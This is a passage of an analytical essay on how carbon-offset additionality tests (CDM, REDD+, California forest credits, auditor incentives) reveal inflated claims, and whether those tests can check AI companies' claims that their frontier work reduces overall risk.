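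The test relies mostly on differences in farm size. When Calel and colleagues compared only farms of nearly equal capacity, the share classed as unnecessary fell to 10%. The result therefore depends on the assumption that larger farms are better investments, which is supported by the fixed costs. But larger farms also require more land and capital, and a developer without credits might have built a smaller farm instead of none. The last row of the table allows for this possibility by assuming that, without credits, the developer would have built only as much capacity as the next-largest worse farm. On that assumption, about 8 million credits were still unnecessary.

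Calel and colleagues also checked whether the test flags too many projects by applying it to about 200 approved applications that they could not match to any wind farm. Developers may have abandoned many of these projects because they would have lost money even with credits, in which case few should look clearly profitable. Only 6.8% did, which suggests that the test does detect real differences in profitability.

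Credits might still have done good indirectly if some of the other farms needed them and helped establish an industry that later built more wind power without credits. To make up for the unnecessary credits, each credit given to the other farms would have had to prevent 2.12 tonnes of emissions instead of one. That would mean those farms had led to half of India's uncredited wind capacity, which is possible but a lot to assume.

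Calel and colleagues calculate that the CDM as a whole would have allowed an extra 6.1 billion tonnes of emissions if its other projects were as bad as the Indian ones. That figure is much less reliable than the one for India, because results vary widely between types of project.

### Chinese factories whose emissions rose

A project that would not have happened without credits can still increase emissions. *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025) studied Chinese manufacturers that sold credits through the CDM, mostly for recovering waste heat, changing fuels or using energy more efficiently. After the projects began, these firms' emissions rose by 49% compared with similar firms that never applied.

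Chen, Ryan and Xu (2024) explain the method in an earlier draft with the same title. They linked CDM proposals to Chinese government records of firms' fuel use, then matched each applicant with three firms with similar emissions before the project. Over the next four years, emissions rose by 25% at firms that proposed a project but did not get it registered. The firms had forecast that the average project would cut emissions by about 20%.

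Developers usually forecast emissions from a single plant or a system within it, such as a boiler, but the economists measured emissions from the whole firm. A new boiler could therefore save as much fuel as promised while the firm's emissions rose because the rest of the factory grew. Sales grew about as fast as emissions, so emissions per unit of output stayed flat.

Much of that growth would have happened without the projects. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025) attributes about 70% of the increase, or 35 of the 49 percentage points, to selection, meaning that firms that were going to grow quickly were more likely to apply and win approval. It attributes the other 14 points to the projects themselves. The 2024 draft attributed 40 points to selection and 9 to the projects, so the split depends a good deal on the model, while the total comes more directly from the data.

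The CDM's screening may have contributed to the selection. An upgrade is worth paying for if it is cheap, or if the firm expects to grow and will get more use out of it. The CDM's Executive Board tried to turn away profitable projects, and raising a project's stated return from 15% to 23% reduced its chance of registration by about seven percentage points. But the Board could not see how fast a firm expected to grow, so rejecting upgrades that looked cheap tended to favour firms that wanted an expensive upgrade because they were about to expand.

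The other 30% arises because efficiency makes production cheaper, which gives a firm a reason to produce more. If an upgrade cuts the emissions from each unit of output by 10%, total emissions fall only if output grows by less than about 11%. In the economists' model, the growth in output outweighs the cut in emissions per unit.

Paying a firm for an upgrade it would have made anyway does not change that firm's emissions, but it lets the buyer of the credits emit more. Paying a firm that needed the money causes an upgrade and an expansion that would not otherwise have happened, so the firm's emissions rise as well as the buyer's. In the 2024 draft, Chen and colleagues estimate that 64% of the registered firms needed the credits. Those projects were additional in the CDM's sense but still increased emissions. Likewise, an AI company could correctly claim that it changed what happened and still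 be wrong that the change was for the better.

According to the same model, stricter screening would not have helped much, because it discourages firms that need the credits and firms that don't in roughly equal proportion. About 30% of credits would still have gone to firms that did not need them. The VoxDev article puts the climate damage at $89 per tonne, compared with gains of $7 for the Chinese sellers and $14 for the European buyers.

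### Which tests were weakest?

*How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, examined each of the CDM's tests and found barrier analysis the weakest. It recommended abolishing barrier analysis as a separate test for individual projects, because auditors often cannot verify a barrier that isn't expressed in money.

They also thought investment analysis was too subjective, especially for large power projects, where income from credits is small compared with the uncertainty in other factors. For the wind farm in the earlier example, credits worth 0.5 a year add less than half as much to the return as selling 10% more electricity would. An auditor who can't rule out those extra sales probably can't tell whether the credits made the difference to whether the project was built.

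They considered common practice analysis more objective because it uses information about a whole industry instead of one developer's account of its own project. They wanted to give it a larger role, but only after setting different thresholds for different technologies and including credited projects in the count by default. They found that another requirement, that developers show they had considered credits before starting a project, largely worked as intended. It screens out developers who apply as an afterthought, but not those who planned to collect credits for something they would have done anyway.

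Cames and colleagues judged that 85% of the projects they covered, and 73% of the credits those projects could generate from 2013 to 2020, were unlikely to represent real and correctly measured reductions. They judged only 2% of projects highly likely to do so. These are expert judgements about types of project, so they do not mean that 85% of individual projects failed. The CDM had also got worse in one respect, because projects with no income except credits made up about two-thirds of its portfolio in 2007 but less than a quarter of the potential credits for 2013 to 2020.

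Investment analysis is still a problem in recent projects. *Evidence of non-additional pig manure offset projects*, an April 2026 preprint by Badgley and Chay of the climate research group CarbonPlan, examined 74 Chinese projects that capture methane from manure and burn it. It found that the developers of 49 projects planned to use the resulting heat or electricity on their farms but left the savings out of their accounts. With those savings included, 18 projects no longer needed credits. Those 18 projects accounted for 31% of the credits that the 74 were expected to earn each year.

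One developer said it needed credits to install manure systems at eight farms in Guangdong province. By its own figures, the project was 3.46 million yuan a year short of being worthwhile. Based on government statistics, the farms probably spend about 12.86 million yuan a year on electricity, and the new generators could supply all the electricity they need. Even if the farms used only a fifth of what the generators produced, the savings would exceed that shortfall.

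Badgley and Chay found most of their evidence about what would have happened without credits in the developers' paperwork. They assumed that farms use as much of the energy as they can, so their estimate is too high if farms use less. In other ways the estimate is cautious. At one group of farms, the developer's figures imply electricity savings worth over 16 million yuan, against a gap of 3.43 million, but Badgley and Chay still classed the project as additional because government statistics showed the farms using much less electricity. With newer statistics, the share of unnecessary credits falls to about 28% and nine projects change category, so the overall estimate is more stable than the classification of any single farm.

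Fourteen of the 22 projects that generated electricity did not need credits, compared with four of the 27 that produced only heat. The researchers probably underestimated the savings from heat, but the pattern fits the other evidence that tests for additionality do worst when a project has other ways to pay for itself.

In defense of offsets, some projects did much better. Destroying HFC-23 scored 68%, over four times the average. Chemical companies normally have no reason to destroy this gas unless a government requires it or someone pays them, so there is little doubt that the credits led them to do it. Cames and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about projects that cut industrial gases, or methane from landfills and coal mines. Probst and colleagues suggest limiting credits to types of project that probably need them. Gold Standard and Verra, another large private certifier, have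 already excluded new wind farms in most countries.

However, the HFC-23 figure comes from only a handful of plants, and nearly a third of their credits still did not represent real reductions, because some plants made extra gas just to destroy it. The plants that destroyed SF6 also had no reason to do so apart from the credits, and they received about six credits for every tonne of emissions they actually prevented.

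## How were baselines inflated, and why did checking not catch it?

A developer earns more credits the more harm it says would have happened without its project. If less harm occurs than it predicted, the project may have prevented the difference, or the prediction may have been too high.

Forest projects have produced the most evidence on inflated baselines. In REDD+ projects (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), developers earn credits for protecting tropical forest that someone would otherwise have cleared. Suppose a developer predicts that 1,000 hectares would be lost without its project. Only 250 are lost, so it claims to have saved 750. But if a similar forest of the same size lost only 300 hectares without any project, the real saving was 50, and the developer received 15 times as many credits as it should have.

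### Deforestation that never came

West, Börner and colleagues (2020) looked for those similar forests in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*. For each of 12 projects, they weighted rural properties that had no project so that the combination, called a synthetic control, had the same deforestation history as the project site. They then measured how much forest those properties lost while the project was running. Crop prices, exchange rates and environmental laws affected both places, so a difference in forest loss between them is better evidence of the project's effect than a difference between the site and an old forecast.

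Only four of the 12 projects had consistently less deforestation than their synthetic controls. The researchers repeated the comparison in places without projects to see how large a gap could arise by chance. Only Maísa's gap stood out from those in the placebo tests, and nearly 40% of its credits still looked unjustified.

Deforestation fell sharply across the Brazilian Amazon between 2004 and 2012, largely because the government had begun to control it. Most of the developers had assumed it would continue at its past rate, so their projects claimed credit for the government's success. The exception was a project in the territory of the Suruí people, whose baseline came from a model built with local participation and predicted less deforestation than the synthetic control showed. This realistic baseline avoided inflating the project's results, but the project still failed to protect the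 forest from illegal loggers and miners.

Brazil's change of policy cannot explain the results in other countries. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 26 sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. None of these countries had seen a comparable national fall in deforestation. Six sites had significantly less deforestation than their controls. For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the controls supported about 5.5 million, or 6%. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions.

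The researchers could not tell how much of this was dishonest. Developers may have misjudged the threat, or they may have exaggerated it to sell more credits. The rules also let developers keep a baseline for ten years, so even an honest forecast could go badly out of date.

### What the industry disputes

Verra, which certified these projects, published a rebuttal within days. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) called the conclusions "patently unreliable", partly because the study covered a small share of the 93 REDD projects then in Verra's registry. Other industry critics said that such studies contradicted one another, relied on global satellite maps that miss deforestation, and left out local threats that only people on the ground would know about.

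The studies seem to disagree about whether the projects achieved anything, but a project can halve deforestation and still claim to have saved many times more forest than it did. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, which covered 40 projects in nine countries, found 47% less deforestation than in matched areas over the first five years. Deforestation in the matched areas was only about 0.4% a year, so this reduction saved little forest.

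*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects, almost half of all those producing credits by 2020. An estimated 36 of the 44 reduced deforestation, but the effect was statistically significant in only 12. Together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Much of that excess came from a few huge projects, and the ratio falls to about 4 without the nine that issued the most credits. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than they had achieved.

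The researchers also tested the complaint about satellite maps. In 36 project areas, the public map showed more deforestation than the developers' own maps, with a median loss of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. They could not repeat the check in the developers' comparison areas, because project documents rarely report deforestation there.

The complaint about local threats is harder to answer because nobody can adjust for an unmeasured factor. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, instead asked how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the excess credits. The strongest influence they could measure was travel time to the nearest town, which affects both where people clear forest and where developers put projects. Of 23 projects, which together had claimed 3.9 times too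 much, five had no excess. A hidden factor as strong as travel time would explain the excess in five more, leaving 13 that had still claimed too much. A factor three times as strong would leave six.

That is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but weaker evidence against any particular project, because a factor twice as strong as travel time could clear 15 of the 23. The researchers reply that nobody has identified such a factor. They are not neutral, either, since five of the six evaluations in the synthesis came from people who also co-wrote it, including West and Guizar-Coutiño. Even so, the industry's specific objections were testable, and the one about maps turned out to be wrong.

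The extra deforestation in the baselines came from choices developers made. They based their forecasts on a "reference area" that they picked themselves. For one project in Peru, they chose land just outside the project's boundary. People could reach that land in about 14 hours on average, compared with more than 25 for the project, and it was 78% forested, compared with 95% for the project. Across 17 projects with published maps, the reference areas were easier to reach and had less forest than the project areas. Developers could also choose among approved forecasting methods. Swinfield and colleagues found that, for most projects, a different method or different settings could have given a more believable forecast.

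### An average that attracts the wrong forests

California tried to take the choice of baseline away from developers. Its carbon market gives forest owners credits at the start of a project if their land holds more carbon than the regional average for similar forest, on the theory that they might otherwise log it down towards that level. Owners can model their own future logging, but the long-run average carbon in the model can't fall below the regional average. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that 89% of the projects it examined had baselines within 5% of the regional average. One developer explained in its paperwork how it used an optimization program to get as close as possible.

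The regional averages therefore decided how many credits most projects received, and some of them combined very different forests. The Southern Cascades region, for example, includes wet coastal forest, which averages 150.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, and two drier areas, which average 120.6 and 100.6. The official average for the region was 121.8, so the owner of an average coastal forest could collect credits for almost 29 tonnes an acre without changing anything. Most of the region's projects are in the coastal forest.

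Badgley and colleagues recalculated the averages using only forest of the same type as each project's. By that measure, 30 million of the 102 million credits they checked, or 29%, should not have been issued. In the most extreme case, a New Mexico project with mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine had enrolled in a category for dry pinyon and juniper woodland, for which the official average was zero. None of the 4.4 million credits it received were justified.

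An average can be accurate for a whole region and still produce too many credits, because owners know what is on their land and only those who expect to gain have a reason to sign up. Economists call this adverse selection. The 29% also doesn't account for whether the owners would have logged at all. Probst and colleagues based their zero for these projects on that question.

### Producing gas in order to destroy it

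A developer can also raise the baseline by making the problem worse. Two Russian chemical sites sold credits for destroying HFC-23 and SF6 under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for projects in countries that had their own emissions targets. One tonne of SF6 counted as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Credits sold for more than €10 each in mid-2011, so destroying a tonne of waste SF6 could earn a plant over €239,000, far more than it cost.

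At first, two of the three projects used a CDM method with safeguards against producing extra waste. In June 2011, they dropped the safeguards and applied the change retroactively to the start of 2010. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, report that the amount of waste gas then jumped to levels the plants had never reached. Most of the increase came from making more waste per tonne of product, so growth in sales does not explain it. The third project never had safeguards, and its waste rose when crediting began. In total, 28 to 33 million credits were excess, or 66% to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards.

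This is unusually strong evidence about a baseline because each plant can be compared with itself under different rules. The timing matches the rule change at both sites and for both gases. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, an earlier study of plants in developing countries, similarly found that plants produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it.

The total effect in the CDM may have been smaller than this suggests. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports on research into 19 projects that received over 540 million credits. Some factories had raised production in the years that set their baselines and received far too many credits, but others received too few, so the total may have been roughly right. The CDM would still have rewarded the factories that pushed up their baselines.

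### Decline as the starting assumption

Sometimes the pessimistic forecast is part of the policy itself. Under Australian rules for biodiversity offsets, a company that clears habitat can compensate by protecting habitat elsewhere. If the protected land is already in good condition, the benefit is "averted loss", the damage it would have suffered without protection. The faster the rules assume unprotected land is declining, the more credit the company receives.

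Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mine clears 100 hectares of woodland and the rules assume that unprotected woodland disappears at 3% a year. Over 20 years, unprotected woodland would shrink by 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. Under that assumption, the mining company can offset the clearing by protecting 219 hectares, which prevents the loss of 100. But if the true rate is 0.5% a year, only about 21 of those 219 hectares would have been lost, so protecting them makes up for only about 21 of the 100 hectares cleared.

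Even if the 3% is right, the result is odd. The policy counts a fall from 319 hectares of woodland to 219 as no net loss, because the baseline also assumes a decline. Without the trade, 219 hectares would still have been left, assuming that the woodland under the mine would have survived.

Averted loss is the case closest to the argument AI companies make. Amodei's claim for Anthropic also compares the present danger with a greater one the world would otherwise have faced. The claim could be true even if the danger grows every year. It could also look impressive only because the company assumed a reckless developer would take its place, just as the mining company's 219 hectares look sufficient only if woodland is disappearing at 3% a year.

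### Why the auditors missed it

Every one of these carbon schemes required an outside auditor to approve projects or check their results. Auditors missed the inflated baselines partly because their job was to check whether developers had followed the rules, and a Californian landowner with an ordinary coastal forest had followed them. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* that nobody asks auditors to judge the rules themselves. They describe nine forest projects whose computer models had been tested on past deforestation. The best model scored 11.7% out of a possible 100%, and three scored under 1%. Certification standards still accepted many forecasts with scores this low as "validated".

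But auditors also missed problems that it was their job to catch. According to the original paperwork for two of the Russian projects, the plants had already been destroying some of their HFC-23 before they could earn credits for it, which reduced the credits they could claim. According to the revised paperwork, they had destroyed none. One auditing firm, Det Norske Veritas, confirmed the first version, and another, Bureau Veritas, confirmed the second. Bureau Veritas also approved reports in which the plants had burned more HFC-23 than they produced.

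Developers usually choose and pay their auditors, so they may prefer lenient ones. Joint Implementation offers some evidence for this. Kollmuss and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 projects and judged whether each had needed credits. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) reports that 77% of the 30 projects approved by Bureau Veritas made implausible claims, compared with 12% of the 24 approved by other firms. Bureau Veritas also won the most business, auditing projects that produced 78% of the scheme's credits. Its popularity grew towards the end of the scheme, while firms that had been popular earlier became less so. People in the market told the researchers that auditors who looked closely at each project generally charged more.

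The sample is small, and it doesn't prove that Bureau Veritas turned good projects into bad ones. Developers with weak projects may have sought out the firm, or the firm may have worked more in countries with weak projects. Either way, a buyer of credits learns little from an auditor's approval if developers with weak projects can find an auditor who will approve them.

Nobody could punish a careless auditor either. An international committee accredited the auditing firms, but it had no power over their work on projects that a host country approved by itself, which produced about 97% of the credits. When one market participant complained about lax audits by Bureau Veritas, the committee could not act. Projects under international supervision were better on average. Ukraine was highly transparent but still issued mostly poor credits, so publishing the documents was not enough on its own.

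Buyers who care about quality would normally correct some of this. Someone who buys weak steel finds out when it bends, and stops buying from that mill. A company that buys a worthless credit notices nothing, because the credit counts the same in its accounts as a good one and often costs less. Romm and colleagues cite an analysis of the 20 companies that used the most credits between 2020 and 2023, in which 87% of the credits came from types of project with a high risk of exaggeration. Certification bodies also collect a fee for each credit they issue. The developer, auditor, certifier and buyer can therefore all be satisfied with a worthless credit, and the people who lose by it are not involved in the sale.

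### Do the reforms work?

The most important change for forests is that developers no longer pick their own reference areas. Under Verra's new method and a similar standard called ART TREES, independent data providers with no stake in the number of credits calculate the average deforestation rate across a whole country or region over the previous five or six years, and that rate becomes the baseline. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement, and their results support that, since badly chosen reference areas were one of the main causes of the excess.

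But it is still a forecast, and in regions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from this kind of forecast by as much as 100%. Errors in both directions may not even out, because a government that expects deforestation to fall has more reason to join than one that expects it to rise. This is the Californian problem on a larger scale. Verra's method also uses computer models to divide the regional figure among individual projects, and the 2026 synthesis found that forecasting models were another large source of error.

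Swinfield and colleagues would rather drop the forecast and track comparison areas while the project runs, as researchers do when they evaluate old projects. Developers worry that they would not know in advance how many credits they would get. That uncertainty makes it harder to raise money, and is probably one reason the market has been slow to adopt the idea for deforestation. Tracking comparison areas would not delay payment, because developers already wait for measurements of their own forest before they receive credits. Certifiers have begun using tracked comparisons for tree planting and for changes in how owners manage their forests.

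Tracking also has weaknesses. A very unusual forest may have no good match, and a developer who knows which land is in the comparison could profit if someone damaged it. West and colleagues, who favour the approach, warn that results can depend on which statistical method is used and that no single method is definitive. No one has yet shown that either reform produces accurate credits. The 2026 studies cover projects certified under the old rules, so researchers can use them to identify which mistakes the new rules remove, but not to measure how well the new rules perform.

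Another option is to issue fewer credits than the estimate implies, as the Paris mechanism does when it adjusts baselines downward. This is sensible for ordinary uncertainty, but it works poorly when some projects exaggerate far more than others, because cutting every project's credits by the same percentage gives good projects the most reason to leave. To correct the total for the 44 forest projects, a certifier would have had to cancel about 91% of every project's credits, including those of the three projects that had claimed too little.

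Romm and colleagues doubt that further adjustments will be enough. Their review concludes that many of the most popular types of project have "intractable quality problems", which have persisted through more than 20 years of attempted reform. They want rules that limit credits to the few types that tend to work, such as capturing landfill gas, and more money for removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it durably. For conservation and renewable energy, they suggest "contribution claims", in which a company says it helped pay for a project but subtracts nothing from its own emissions. An inflated baseline then does much less damage, because nobody has used it to justify emitting more.

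Swinfield and colleagues are more hopeful about forests, at least if buyers accept far fewer credits at much higher prices. The disagreement is partly because each side has different projects in mind. Researchers can estimate what would have happened to a patch of the Peruvian Amazon by looking at thousands of other patches that nobody protected. A forecast about something with no close equivalent is much harder to check, however independent the forecaster is.

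## Can tests made for offset projects be applied to an AI company?

An offset developer claims its benefit would not have happened otherwise. An AI company makes the same claim about its safety work, but it also claims the harm it risks would have happened anyway. A landfill operator who burns methane for credits needs only the first claim, because burning it puts nobody in danger. Anthropic needs both because, by its own account, its technology could contribute to a catastrophe.

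Carbon markets once gave credits for something similar. From 2007, the CDM let developers earn credits for new coal-fired power stations if someone would otherwise have built dirtier ones. *Coal Power in the CDM* (Lazarus and Chandler, 2011) examined the 45 projects that had applied, all in India and China. The developers expected a total of 451 million credits over the projects' lifetimes, but the paper estimated 132 million. Every Indian developer had named an older, less efficient type of plant as the alternative, even though rising coal prices and government policy were already pushing the industry towards the newer type.

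Common practice analysis should have revealed this, but it excludes plants that apply for credits, and nearly all the efficient plants had applied. In a follow-up note, *Can Concerns with CDM Coal Power Projects be Addressed* (2011), Lazarus and Chandler called the result "tautological", since no plant could ever count as common. A UN panel found that over half of the credits issued to coal plants probably resulted from overestimation, and the CDM's board suspended the method.

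The coal developers mistakenly assumed that someone else would certainly build a coal plant if they didn't, and that it would use outdated technology. An AI company makes the second mistake if it compares its safeguards with those its rivals had three years ago.

### A formula for the whole claim

The four claims behind the AI companies' argument fit into one formula:

net risk reduction = s·r − c + b(1 − t) − a

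- c is the risk from the company's own systems.
- r is the risk there would be if rivals filled all of the company's place, serving its customers and building equivalent systems.
- s is the share of its place that rivals would really fill.
- b is the risk that the world avoids because others adopt the company's safety work.
- t is the share of that work that would have come anyway.
- a is the risk the company adds by speeding up or provoking its rivals.

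Without the company, rivals partly replace it, which adds a risk of s·r, and other people do some of its safety work, which removes a risk of t·b. With the company, c and a are added to the world's risk and all of b is removed. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the formula, and a positive answer means that the company makes the world safer. In the invented example near the start, the company's careful work and its influence on others each lowered the risk by one percentage point and its effect on the race raised it by three, so the answer was minus one.

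The first two terms show that a company doesn't necessarily reduce risk by being safer than its rivals. If rivals would replace only half of what it builds, its systems must be less than half as dangerous as theirs for building them to reduce risk, leaving aside its effects on other companies. People who say "others would build it" rarely say how much others would build, and listeners can easily assume they mean all of it. According to Earthjustice, an environmental law group, American agencies often make a similar assumption about fossil fuels. They assume that if they reject a project, someone else will supply nearly all of the same fuel, which makes almost any project look harmless.

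The replaced shares s and t, one for the models and one for the safety work, can each fall anywhere between zero and one. Certifiers treat additionality as a yes-or-no question. *Partial Additionality* (Newlin and Moffa, 2025) criticizes this approach because many projects get only a small part of their money from credits. A yes-or-no answer would fit an AI company even less well, since rivals might copy its chatbot within months but never copy its security.

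An effect can also be additional because it happens sooner. In research on housing subsidies, the UK government (2023) counts an effect as additional if the support makes it happen at all, makes it larger or brings it forward. If rivals would have built the same systems two years later, s is close to zero for those two years and close to one afterwards. The company then has to show that the world was better off getting the systems early.

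### The same evidence counts on both sides

An AI company wants s to be high, so that most of the danger would have existed without it, and t to be low, so that it deserves credit for its safety work. But much of the evidence for a high s is also evidence for a high t. Rivals that have the money, chips and talent to build the same models probably also employ people who could have invented the same safety methods. Some of Anthropic's founders, for example, would presumably have gone on doing safety research at OpenAI or elsewhere.

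This suggests that, to be consistent, anyone who argues that rivals are close substitutes in building models must accept that the rivals, or somebody else, might have done some of the safety work too. A company that claims a large gap between s and t needs separate evidence for it.

Models bring in money and much safety work does not, so a rival might be able to do the safety work but unwilling to pay for it, which could make t lower than s. A company could support this by citing cases where a rival knew about a safeguard and chose not to use it. But universities and governments can do some safety research without training a frontier model, which could make t higher than s.

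Hiring can also make b look larger than it is. ECGI's *The shaky logic of corporate emission reduction claims* describes a company that cuts its reported emissions by buying recycled materials. If the supply of recycled materials is fixed, other buyers have to use more new material, and total emissions stay the same. Similarly, an AI company that hires ten safety researchers from a rival has moved their work from one company to another, so it should count only what they achieve beyond what they would have achieved in their old jobs.

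The rule applies to critics as well. Someone who says that the safety methods would have appeared anyway, because the field is full of capable people, has largely conceded that the models would have too. A critic who blames a company for breakthroughs nobody else could have made should consider whether its safety work was equally hard to replace.

Under the Paris rules, an offset project developer's figures must match what it showed its lenders. By the same standard, if an AI company told investors that competitors would struggle to match its models and told the public that competitors would have built them anyway, it would have to explain how both could be true.

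### Which test bears on which term?

| Offset test | Term | Question for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Investment analysis | s, t | Would others have found the models, or the safety work, worth paying for? |
| Common practice analysis | s, t | Were others already doing it? |
| Dominance test | s, t | Did a developer with less money and fewer chips do it independently? |
| Legal requirements | t | Did a law already require the safety work? |
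| Baseline | r | How dangerous would the likely replacement have been? |
| Measuring the project's own emissions | c | How dangerous are the company's own systems? |
| Comparison areas | b | Did companies that adopted the work become safer than those that did not? |
| Leakage | a | Did rivals speed up or cut corners in response? |
| Lock-in analysis | None | Do the company's investments commit it to continuing even if the risks grow? |

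Common practice analysis has the same problem with AI companies as with coal plants. Frontier companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. If an investigator excludes every rival that learned from the company, there may be none left to count, and everything the company did will look unique. If the investigator includes them all, practices they copied from the company will count as evidence that it wasn't needed. The dominance test has a similar weakness, because independent developers are hard to find.

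### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers could compare forest projects with similar unprotected forests, but there is only one AI industry, and nobody can observe how it would have developed without Anthropic or OpenAI. They can still study parts of the claim, such as whether a rival used a safety method before the company published it.

Small differences are especially hard to measure. Lazarus and Chandler found that the boiler technology earning the credits probably cut a coal plant's emissions by 2% to 4%, while other factors, such as the cooling system and the quality of the coal, could change its efficiency by 7% or more. They doubted that any revision of the rules could fix this. If an AI company and its likely replacement are both fairly careful, the difference between r and c could be much smaller than the uncertainty about either.

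AI risk also has no agreed unit. Scientists can convert methane and other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, so a certifier can add them up. Aviation also has a numerical standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do. People can learn from these limits that harm is possible, but not how likely it is. The companies also measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and their competitors' models.

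The risk that AI adds is easier to estimate for events like cyberattacks than for losing control of an AI system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past attacks to estimate the risk without AI, then works out how much AI adds. Losing control of an AI system can't happen without AI, so the method doesn't work in the same way there. It can still compare one company's systems with another's, but there are no past catastrophes to use as data.

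Even with an agreed unit, companies' risks can simply be added together only when they are small. If three companies each had an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 87.5%, and removing one would lower it only to 75%. So c has to be the amount by which the company's systems raise the total risk, here 12.5 points. Uncomfortably, this means a company's own recklessness counts for less when its rivals are more reckless.

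*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that thinking in terms of added risk justifies taking unacceptable risks. A commenter replies that AI companies instead claim their contribution improves the odds of a good future. Amodei does make that claim, but it requires stronger evidence, because showing that a company adds little risk does not show that it reduces any.

To receive credits, a CDM developer had to satisfy an auditor and a board, however lax they were. AI companies receive no such credits, and no authority reviews their claims. An AI company can say that it makes the world safer and benefit from the claim, for example by attracting recruits, without submitting any evidence. The lack of an authority makes testing harder and gives AI companies more freedom to exaggerate than offset developers had.

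A company's choices also change the baseline. Russian chemical plants could produce extra waste gas and then earn credits for destroying it. An AI company could likewise provoke its rivals into rushing, even unintentionally, and then point to their rushed systems as proof that it is the safer builder. In the formula, r should be the risk rivals would have posed if the company had never influenced them. Investigators can't use the risk they observe at rivals today, because it includes the effects of any harm the company did by provoking them and any good it did by teaching them.

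Beliefs about rivals can have the same effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Savior's Trap", in which each developer thinks its rivals are less safe and hurries to beat them, raising the risk for everyone. The paper gives Amodei as an example. He rejects that reading of his strategy, writing that the race to the top is about setting an example for the industry, not about hurrying to finish a safe system before someone else finishes an unsafe one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies' safety rules take competitors' expected risks into account when setting how much risk to accept, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

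Finally, an AI catastrophe could be irreversible. Offset schemes can survive many bad projects because only the average result matters. When American developers fill in wetlands, regulators often make them pay for two or three times as much new wetland, in case some of it fails. Extra safety research can't make up for a catastrophe afterwards. A careful company also wouldn't be spared if a careless one caused a catastrophe. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them stood to gain.

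Irreversibility is a good reason to demand a wide margin before accepting a company's claim. But it doesn't settle what the company should do, because if the claim is true, closing the company would also make an irreversible disaster more likely.

### Are AI companies being singled out?

Governments rarely require proof that a subsidy changed what its recipients did. *The Additionality Double Standard* (Salzman and Weisbach, 2024) points out that any subsidy may pay people for what they would have done anyway. An American tax credit for low-income housing has helped finance about three million homes since 1986, and developers have never had to show that they would not have built them without it. Medicare pays for health insurance that many older people could have bought themselves.

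Salzman and Weisbach think offsets seem different from housing subsidies mainly because of how people describe them. People see offset buyers as polluters breaking a promise, treat emissions as a harm and housing as a benefit, and measure offsets against a fixed target. But one could also describe housing policy as preventing a harm, homelessness, and a wasted subsidy leaves someone without a home.

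This is a fair argument about subsidies, but it is less persuasive for AI companies. When a housing developer takes a tax credit it did not need, the government wastes money, but the building does not endanger the neighbours. An AI company that is wrong about its effect on the world has exposed everyone to extra risk. The companies also introduced the comparison themselves, to justify building something they consider dangerous.

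Testing only the companies that say they reduce risk would be unfair, though. A company that builds equally dangerous systems without making that claim would escape scrutiny, and others would learn not to make it. The formula applies to any frontier company, whether or not it makes the claim.

Salzman and Weisbach also say that strict proof is worth demanding when many applicants would have acted anyway and when checking is feasible and inexpensive relative to the harm of being wrong. There are few frontier AI companies and the stakes are enormous, so even an expensive investigation of each would be worthwhile. The obstacle is feasibility. Where strict proof is impractical, governments often use a proxy, for example by treating low income as a sign that someone could not have afforded health care.

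A good proxy is easy to observe and hard for the claimant to influence. Salzman and Weisbach criticize Verra's legal test on these grounds, because giving credit only for what the law doesn't require "simply invites less regulation". An AI company that earns praise for doing more than the law requires has the same reason to want a weak law, so an investigator should also look at what the company lobbied for.

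### Which tests carry over?

The legal test applies in full to an AI company, with that check on lobbying. So do the requirements to use evidence from the time of a decision, to give investors and the public the same account, and to see whether the conclusion holds under small changes in the assumptions. None of these requires a control group or a unit of risk.

Investment analysis, common practice analysis, the dominance test and comparisons between companies partly apply to an AI company. They can help show whether others would have built a particular model or adopted a particular safeguard, but investigators can't use them to judge the company as a whole. Lock-in analysis also partly applies. Investigators can examine whether a company's debts and contracts would stop it from slowing down, but AI has no equivalent of a limit on emissions per megawatt-hour.

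The method for calculating offset credits cannot be applied to an AI company, because no AI company can measure how much risk its safety work has removed well enough to compare it with the danger of its next model.

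## Would other companies have built the same systems, and how soon?

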